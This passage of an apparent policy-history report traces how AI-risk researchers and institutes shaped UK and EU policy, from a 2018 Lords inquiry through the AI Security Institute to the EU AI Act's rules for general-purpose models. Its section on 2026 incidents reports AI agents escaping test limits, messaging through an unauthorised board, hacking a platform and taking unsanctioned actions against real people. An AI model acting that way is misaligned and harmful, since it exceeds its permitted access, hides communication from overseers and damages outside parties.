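In its reply, the government agreed with the committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to act. Ministers still started from this position in 2021. The part of the inquiry that most clearly lasted in policy was therefore its argument for leaving the rules largely as they were. The committee had also proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but none was held by then.

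### The all-party group for future generations

CSER's next project, an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for future generations, did not depend on officials accepting any claim about AI. Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge PhD student, and her co-authors recommended such a group in a 2018 paper. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, another REF case, CSER researchers then set one up with MPs and peers from several parties, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year.

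Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to keep a database of parliamentarians and their interests, adapt a standard message to each one, and use cold emails and MPs' constituency surgeries to find allies. They also recommend focusing on a few MPs at first.

The APPG for Future Generations held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, with talks by CSER researchers, and began an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking. It reported costs of £63,500 for the 13 months to June 2021. That is cheap for regular contact with legislators, though AI was only one of several subjects the group covered.

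The all-party parliamentary group's (APPG's) most ambitious associated project was a Future Generations Bill led by John Bird, a peer who became the group's co-chair in February 2019. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advised on the draft. CSER announced a launch in Parliament for 12 February 2020, organised by Bird's office, the APPG and a campaign backed by the Big Issue Group, the publisher Bird had co-founded. The bill did not become law.

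Bird told Cambridge that neither his campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without CSER's work. He knows his own reasons best, but he was friendly with the researchers and may have wanted to be generous. Wales had also passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015, which a British campaigner could have used as a model without ever hearing of CSER. The centre's influence on the APPG is clearer, because its researchers proposed the group and then ran it.

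### The sentence on non-aligned AGI

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means pursuing goals other than the ones people intended.

An earlier passage is more guarded. It says the advances AI researchers promised had always been "about 20 years away" and puts the effects of existing systems first. But it also describes concern about AI safety as "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field" and commits the government to taking the possibility of AGI seriously, a subject the Lords committee had set aside three years earlier.

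Two actions accompany the sentence in the strategy. The government's Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, including the value of research infrastructure and the state of technical expertise in government. Officials would also work with national security staff and leading researchers on catastrophic risks. The list of governance actions says the aim of this second action is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" such risks, while the summary table says it is to learn what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI" and mitigate them, with a timescale of 12 months and beyond. The strategy gives neither action a budget.

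It is not clear who deserves credit for the strategy's mention of non-aligned AGI. The Oxford case covers events only up to December 2020, and neither Cambridge case mentions the strategy. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, written by GovAI staff with an obvious interest in the subject, describes the strategy without naming anyone as the source of its section on long-term risk. The government thanked its AI Council, a group of outside experts whose roadmap of January 2021 had called for a national strategy. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy back to a 2017 review of the British AI industry. These last two accounts help explain why there was a strategy, but not why it mentioned non-aligned AGI.

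The UK government's endnotes cite no source for the sentence itself, but they cite three for the earlier passage on AGI. The first is a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", by Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The second is Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The third is a paper on the ethics of AI by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Russell knew the British advocates. The Future of Life Institute lists him with Bostrom and Price among the speakers at an event that it and CSER held with Policy Exchange, a London think tank.

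Someone working on the strategy knew the advocates' arguments well enough to cite them. Drafters sometimes add references to support a position they have already chosen, but even then they have to know where to look. The citations are therefore fairly strong evidence that the expert network's published work influenced the text.

It is much weaker evidence for any particular adviser. CLTR is a plausible candidate because it had published its case on extreme risks, *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), three months before the strategy, and Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. But officials could have got both the wording and the citations from Russell's book, as in the earlier process-tracing example where rival advisers use the same phrase. With that example's figures, and a 0.4 chance of finding this evidence without CLTR's influence, the probability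 of influence rises only from 0.3 to 0.39. These numbers are guesses, but any similar ones would still leave CLTR's influence uncertain.

The APPG may also have influenced the strategy. Cambridge reports that the group advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, one of the departments behind the strategy, but gives no details of the advice. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to follow up a meeting by asking their government contact for the "action notes", which list what officials have agreed to do. A note from before September 2021 that mentioned AGI would be strong evidence of who was responsible.

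The Lords report on extreme risks appeared in December 2021, too late to have influenced the sentence. Evidence that witnesses gave earlier in that inquiry could still have reached officials in other ways.

### How far to trust the impact cases

Much of the evidence above comes from documents that universities wrote to obtain a good score. The REF required each case to describe the research and its effects, and to list up to ten corroborating sources, which could include testimonials. The form had no section for failed attempts, rival explanations or what would have happened without the research.

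The quality of corroboration varied a good deal, even within a single case.

| Claim | Corroboration listed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| FHI informed the Commons committee's call for an AI commission | The committee's report | At most, that the committee drew on FHI's evidence |
| LCFI shaped the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Testimonial from an official who received its advice | LCFI affected the centre's design |
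| CSER's research led to the APPG for Future Generations | Testimonial from a member of the group's secretariat | CSER's founding role, as described by a colleague |
| CSER's work led to the Future Generations Bill | Testimonial from the group's co-chair | What moved the bill's sponsor |
| CSER had "a significant influence" on a European Commission white paper on AI | A copy of CSER's advice | CSER gave advice |

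The last claim may be true, but a copy of what CSER sent cannot show what the Commission did with it.

Selection is also a problem. The University of Oxford submitted 220 case studies for more than 3,600 researchers, or about one for every 16. A university picks the work with the best story, so it leaves out ignored submissions and cancelled meetings. RAND Europe's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (2023) covers more than 6,000 cases from across British research, but it can't give a success rate because nobody recorded the attempts that failed.

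The evidence in the cases improved between assessments. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, written for the 2014 exercise, supports its claim of Bostrom's "large impact on policy" mostly with invitations, advisory roles and press interviews. It also cites a meeting of an American bioethics commission, quoting a closing summary that members had "heard a lot" about value and risk. For the 2021 exercise, the university could at least cite numbered paragraphs in parliamentary reports.

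The guide by Rios Rojas and colleagues has a related weakness. Its methods were sensible for collecting practical tips, but they rely heavily on the advisers' own view of whether the advice worked. The guide's six examples of policy engagement are based on interviews with six CSER experts and one broker between scientists and government. For other parts of the guide, the team also surveyed CSER staff and held a focus group with 26 of them, but interviewed only one policymaker.

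### Results by the end of 2022

The advisers gained access to policymakers early but secured wording on long-term risk in policy documents only later. They helped shape one institution, which worked mainly on other problems. None of the documents imposed a duty on AI developers, and the strategy included no funding for its promises on long-term safety.

The new wording did not immediately change the direction of policy either. In July 2022, ten months after the strategy, the government published plans for regulating AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government wanted existing regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Officials who regarded AGI as hypothetical could read that as a reason not to address it. This suggests that the strategy's sentence on non-aligned AGI did not mark a firm change of mind.

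The advisers also made less visible gains. By the time Rios Rojas and colleagues compiled their list, CSER had worked with the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and several parliamentary committees. LCFI had used a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust to employ researchers who learned how to write for officials. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) named Jess Whittlestone, a former LCFI researcher who had co-written LCFI's studies of AI ethics, as its first head of AI policy, responsible for promoting its recommendations (*CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, 2021). CLTR's chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been a policy adviser in a secretary of state's office.

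Judged in 2022, the decade's results were arguably modest, and none was a change in policy. In Kingdon's theory, such preparation matters mainly when a policy window opens. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and when the government set up an AI taskforce in 2023, some people in London already knew both the officials and the argument about long-term AI risk.

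## British government case history, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, British ministers still held that existing regulators could deal with AI without a new law. By November, the government had hosted an international summit on the most capable models and created a public body to test them. Many of the steps in between have exact dates, so this change is easier to explain than the sentence on AGI in the 2021 strategy.

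### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which kept its earlier position. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, and proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. The white paper mentioned existential risk from AGI only briefly, among unlikely but severe risks that officials should monitor.

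Earlier that month, the government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. They compared it to the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its purpose was mainly industrial, to help Britain build and adopt foundation models. Safety was included largely because public trust depended on it.

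Eleven days before that announcement, the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth argued that a few companies were racing towards a technology they did not know how to control, and that governments should intervene.

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement listed disinformation, national security and existential threats among the risks they had discussed. On 7 June, in Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Five days later he told an audience at London Tech Week that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He also said that the same three companies had agreed to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June he made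 Hogarth chair of the taskforce. The taskforce had been set up eight weeks earlier to help British industry catch up, but Hogarth wanted the leading companies to slow down.

The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Before the summit, the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which set out five scenarios for 2030. The report found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, but added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely.

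The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to cooperate and to meet again, but accepted no binding limits.

On the second day the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Hogarth continued to chair. According to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, AISI would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government called the most unlikely but extreme case. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, officials gave two further reasons for a public body: some tests need secret national security knowledge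 that only governments have, and ministers could not regulate AI well until they understood it better.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Ministers probably wanted a taskforce because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. But ChatGPT does not explain why the taskforce turned to safety. In April 2023, after nearly five months of publicity about ChatGPT, ministers were still describing an industrial project, and no other government responded to ChatGPT by calling a summit on loss of control.

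The public letters came early enough to influence only some of the government's actions. An open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models appeared on 22 March, a week before the white paper. That was too late for ministers to redraft the paper, so the lack of a response in it is very weak evidence of how they saw the letter. The letter may still have affected them in April and May. The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which the heads of the three companies signed, came out on 30 May, too late to explain why Number 10's statement of 24 May mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement may have made the summit easier to announce the following week.

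The companies' own warnings fit the timing best, because the phrase appears in a statement that their leaders agreed with Sunak on the day they met him. The statement shows that he was willing to endorse the concern, but not that they had persuaded him of it, since officials normally settle much of such a statement before the meeting. The companies also had something to gain. A government that worried mainly about future models might ask less about the ones already on sale, and voluntary testing was easier for the companies to accept than a law.

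The influence of personal networks is harder to date. Hogarth knew the leading laboratories well, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. People like these could explain a danger to a prime minister interested in technology faster than a select committee could. But their appointments are ambiguous evidence of influence. Sunak may have appointed Hogarth because Hogarth's essay changed his mind, or he may have already changed his mind and wanted somebody like Hogarth. A record of conversations between the two men before 24 May would help to distinguish these explanations.

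Sunak's wish for an international role best explains the choice of a summit. Britain had left the EU, which was already negotiating a law on AI, and could not match American companies' spending, but a medium-sized country with good universities and a well-known laboratory might lead on safety. This ambition does not explain the interest in loss of control, because it could also have led to a summit on medical AI or jobs. Someone had to bring the argument about loss of control to Number 10, and by 2023 company heads, investors and former members of the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge were among those who could.

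The most plausible explanation is that these causes worked together. ChatGPT opened a policy window, the companies and a small network of advisers described the problem as one of safety, and Sunak saw a role for Britain in addressing it. Kingdon's theory also predicts that such a window favours a proposal prepared in advance. The taskforce only partly fits that prediction. Advocates had spent a decade preparing the argument and the people, but the institution was largely improvised, because ministers had designed it for something else and changed its purpose while setting it up.

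### The critics of 2023

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported for Politico that people and organisations linked to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans. The critics in her report worried mainly that a small, well-funded network had shifted the government's attention from present dangers, such as discrimination, to speculative ones. Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, also criticised the summit.

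The first complaint seems fair as a description of who got the jobs. It is weaker as an explanation of the change, because most of the taskforce's staff and partners arrived in the summer, after Sunak had spoken of existential threats and announced the summit. They had more influence on how the government carried out the policy than on whether it adopted one.

Defenders could also point to AISI's remit, which at its launch included bias and misinformation, and to the Government Office for Science's remark that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely. Officials who had simply adopted the advocates' view would be unlikely to have written that remark. The complaint about the guest list is harder to answer, because participants at a summit that includes company heads but leaves out most trade unions will hear more about some risks than others, whatever the merits of the argument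 about extinction.

Critics on the other side thought the institute would slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own testing, Eastern Eye recalled in 2026.

The worry about closeness to the companies came back in 2026, when Clifford took a job with Anthropic. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the job as a global lobbying role and saw a clear conflict of interest in Clifford's plan to stay on as chair of ARIA. The job is not evidence about the advice he gave in 2023, but it does mean that ministers weighing the companies' warnings have to ask who else advising them has worked for the companies or may do so later.

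### A new name and a missing law

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". At the end of 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a supporter of the policy, complained that the government had still not introduced a bill and blamed competing priorities. The promise was still unkept in September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill.

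AISI had been closely tied to Sunak, but it survived the change of government. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, the subjects that Sunak's critics had wanted to keep. The government's statements and funding that year suggest that it remained concerned about loss of control, although many people took the new name as a retreat from concern about advanced AI. In a letter that he placed in the parliamentary libraries in 2025, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report for the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund for alignment research. DSIT's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said that present methods of control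 would probably be insufficient for more capable systems.

The emphasis did move towards misuse. The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone build a weapon) and criminal misuse first among its risk areas. A home secretary can see why all three matter without having a view on superintelligence.

The institute's ties to the prime minister also grew closer. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had earlier worked at GovAI and OpenAI, became the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between AISI and Number 10 (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government's website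 now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, rather than under the technology department.

No law gives AISI the power to demand a model. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest one. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, and a government spokesperson replied that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model only the week before. Both statements can be true, because the companies have cooperated a good deal since Sunak obtained their promises in June 2023 but choose when to do so. In her September letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements".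 In October Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Parliament's magazine *The House*, described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. If AISI pressed ministers for legal powers, it could lose the goodwill on which its access now depends.

### The incidents of 2026

The institute's dependence on goodwill mattered more after July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began to cause trouble outside the laboratory. That month several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. On 28 July the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests, which it described a week later in its *Incident Report*. It had set agents a cyber security challenge 122 times, with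 access to the open internet and some safety filters off, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, forced some of its services offline. The prime minister believed AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was behind it. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that organisations had told the National Cyber Security Centre of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

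### The letter of 29 November

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress worried them. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 29 November and signed by two of the institute's directors. Henry de Zoete appears to be the same man who advised Sunak on AI in 2023. At Burnham's request, the government published the four-page letter on 30 November, while he was giving evidence to MPs.

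The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one in turn, with little or no human involvement. In its central judgement, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), an article for Politics.co.uk, the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun, which is an argument for acting before such evidence exists.

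Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives the fullest summary of the evidence in the letter. Part of it came from the institute's three years of testing, and part from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers:

- In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision. In February the figure had been below 1 per cent.
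- An average OpenAI researcher directed agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year.
- Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

Woollacott cites AISI tests that measured the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

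The directors thought the danger could arise without full automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and an error that those systems miss could pass into the next generation of models. The directors also pointed out that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments could therefore learn about a capability long after it was developed.

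By Inc. Russia's account, the letter included substantial caveats. The directors conceded that they did not know when development would accelerate or by how much, and that shortages of computing power or training data, or the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it. Much of the evidence also rested on the companies' assessments of themselves. A company can choose among several definitions of a task led by its model, and if it sells that model, it has no reason to choose the least flattering one. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is probably too large for the definition alone to explain, but outsiders cannot check it.

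### Burnham's evidence

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. He told its members that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree on one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He read out the letter's main conclusion, including the words about uncertainty. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

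He proposed four "guardrails" for international agreement, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
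- AI serves science, medicine and other good purposes, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This is a more serious step than a speech, because cabinet committees can take decisions that bind the whole government. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda during Britain's presidency in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit that November. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, and said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. That evening his office published his two-page letter to the Liaison Committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, adds that the King was to host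 a session on principles for AI at the palace that Friday.

Downing Street said the Budget included £500 million of new funding, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new funding covers AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models, so AISI will receive only part of it.

None of this placed a legal duty on model developers. AISI's planned standards for them, on monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research, were to be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia. The one bill that Burnham promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, deals with essential services, data centres and IT providers. Two of the four guardrails, on incident reports and independent checks, would be fairly easy to write into British law without waiting for the G20, but Burnham asked the companies to be transparent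 instead. On the ladder of outcomes, the November statement achieved attention at the highest level, official wording and new machinery inside the government, but not the binding rule that Burnham's party had promised in 2024.

### The adviser or the incidents

AISI's influence on what Burnham said is easy to show, because he quoted the letter, named the institute and had the text published. Few claims of influence by an adviser have such clear evidence. That evidence does not necessarily show that AISI influenced his decisions, though. A prime minister does not set up a cabinet committee and choose a theme for a G20 presidency because of a letter written the day before. Either AISI had been giving the same advice for some time, or Burnham had decided for other reasons and wanted a document from experts to support him, or both.

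The timing suggests that AISI was not the sole cause. Its technology chief had worked part-time in Number 10 since August 2025, so a prime minister could have heard much of this advice a year earlier. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. He may not have been convinced of its importance early on. HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks* reports that he admitted he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet, but it is an automated summary of a *Daily Mail* article and so a weak source. By September he was defending the appointment in the Commons, after questions prompted by an Anthropic researcher's public estimate that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. The incidents seem the most likely reason that the subject became a higher priority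 in those months.

But the incidents do not explain why Burnham talked about systems that build their successors. As far as anyone knew, the attack on the DWP was the work of people using AI tools. A prime minister reacting to it alone would have talked about cyber defence, as Burnham also did at some length. The ministers' advisers who met the head of CeSIA had treated Mythos purely as a cyber threat. Burnham drew a conclusion about control from a similar kind of event, and AISI is the likeliest reason for the difference.

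The two causes are also linked, because an adviser that runs experiments can produce some of the events that later make people listen to its advice. One of the summer's incidents happened in AISI's own tests, and the institute chose to publish it.

The American case shows that incidents alone do not make a government adopt a principle of human control. The US government knew about the same incidents and had heard the same warnings from the companies, but Donald Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails in September, as the Associated Press (2026) noted in its report on Burnham's evidence. The United States also has an institute like AISI, but with about one eighth of the budget, so a stronger adviser may have made the difference in Britain. It is at least as likely that the two leaders wanted different things, and that even a larger institute would have had little effect on a president who had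 decided not to listen.

Without AISI, Burnham would still have spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend and could have heard about recursive self-improvement from them. But they had products to sell, so MPs would have had good reason to discount the claim. Sunak's 2023 decision gave Burnham a public body that could make the same claim and support it with some of its own tests, although many of the figures in the letter still came from the companies.

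## European Union case history: rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act

While British ministers relied on voluntary testing, the European Union passed a law that requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Several drafts of the law were published or leaked between 2021 and 2024, so readers can see when each rule appeared and what advocates were asking for at the time.

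### From uses to general-purpose systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, the draft adapted the method of EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets requirements before selling it. The draft's requirements depended on an AI system's purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and placed almost no requirements on most others.

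A large language model does not fit this scheme well, because the same model can both sort job applications and suggest recipes. Under the draft, a company that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, although only the developer knew how the model was trained and could change it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began working on the AI Act before a draft existed. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI commented on the Commission's earlier white paper, published an open letter from European AI researchers, and released a position paper in August 2021. It developed its position with outside academics, including academics at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

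In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated the first text with an article on general-purpose AI systems. The article exempted these systems, so selling one would not in itself bring any duties. Those would fall on whoever used the system for a regulated purpose under their own name. This was a poor result for anyone worried about loss of control, but it created a legal category to which later drafts could add duties. The French presidency proposed duties for general-purpose systems in the spring of 2022. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records that the Council unanimously adopted its position that December. The position extended some of the high-risk requirements to these systems but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply.

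ChatGPT came out only six days before ministers adopted that position, so it cannot explain why the category existed. Governments had been arguing about the category for a year, and members of Parliament since the summer. FLI's campaign fits the dates better. Its list of documents includes the 2021 paper and a joint civil society letter on general-purpose systems from October 2022. But the dates show only that FLI could have influenced the text. Officials who had read about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could have noticed the gap themselves, and large technology companies were lobbying on the same article. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, concluded that the companies were winning because both Council and Parliament had put off the difficult decisions.

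### Parliament's position

ChatGPT had more effect on Parliament's next steps. By March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the German conservative Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk and wrote separate duties for "foundation models" in a new Article 28b.

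On 17 April, while they were working on this text, twelve MEPs, including both rapporteurs, published an open letter responding to the call for a pause in AI training. They disagreed with some of its more alarming statements but shared the concern that very powerful AI was developing faster than expected. They promised rules for foundation models and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden to convene a summit. The MEPs' letter is good evidence that the people drafting the law were paying attention to the pause letter, but weaker evidence that the pause letter changed the law, because the rapporteurs had already proposed duties for systems like ChatGPT.

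Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Its Article 28b would have required developers of foundation models to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list reflected concerns about discrimination and surveillance that rights groups had raised for years, and it did not include loss of control over AI.

FLI responded the next month with *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), which welcomed Article 28b but wanted it to cover all general-purpose systems, including ones that can act or plan over longer periods. The paper also asked for outside assessment of these systems, a new EU agency, and checks by developers on who their customers were and how they used the models. It discussed bias and disinformation as well as chemical and biological weapons, and mentioned alignment failures only briefly.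 FLI was thus asking for rules that would help with long-term AI risk while giving legislators several other reasons to adopt them.

### The dispute of late 2023

In her State of the Union speech on 13 September, von der Leyen quoted the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No European leader of her rank had endorsed the concern so plainly. But the Commission could not impose its view on the Council, and within ten weeks France, Germany and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models from the binding rules. Developers would instead follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing how a model was built and how well it performs.

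The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They also wanted European companies to be able to compete with American ones. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists French president Emmanuel Macron's open lobbying for exemptions among the influences on the Act, along with Big Tech and LAION, a German open-source group. Macron had the Paris start-up Mistral in mind. Mistral's chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. Mistral's German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, also had easy access to ministers.

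The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the proposal that November. FLI argued that a model is already a product because developers charge for access to it. Choices made in training also affect every application built on the model, and the companies that build those applications cannot undo those choices. A voluntary code would not help if a company left it, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation. Model cards were already common practice and were based on the developer's own assessment.

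Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. All developers of general-purpose models would have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies building on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The evaluations would have to include attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46.

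Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called this a major victory for the developers because the deal had removed most of the duties Parliament wanted. That is fair for ordinary models, but it understates the rules that survived for the most capable ones, since the three governments had wanted no binding model rules at all.

### What the 10^25 threshold does

The Act attaches the heavier duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities directly before testing, so the legislators added a proxy. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

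A common approximation of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A developer can use it to predict before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the threshold.

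The developer of a model that crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, unless it can show that the model does not present systemic risks. Crossing the threshold does not mean that the model is dangerous or bar the developer from selling it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, and can change the threshold without a new law.

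Training computation is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation, and can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer in use, so a capable model may fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers use more computation for training. Corporate Europe Observatory thought in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. A year later, Meyer (2025) wrote in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the threshold probably covered many of the most powerful models.

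### FLI's requests beside the adopted text

The table compares FLI's July 2023 proposals with the final Act.

| FLI's proposal | Adopted rule | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| One legal category for all general-purpose AI, without a separate class of foundation models | One category, with a stricter tier inside it | The Council |
| Duties in the Act itself, rather than in later Commission measures | Adopted | Parliament |
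| A new EU agency, the AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission | Parliament |
| Checks on customers throughout a system's life | Not adopted | Microsoft and OpenAI, by FLI's account, supported versions of this |
| Outside assessment of every general-purpose system | Not adopted; developers evaluate their own models | Some rights groups |

The requests FLI won matched positions that either the Council or Parliament already held, and most of its requests that went further than both failed. This is roughly what one would expect if FLI had little influence on the final negotiations, though it could have affected the positions that the Council and Parliament brought to them.

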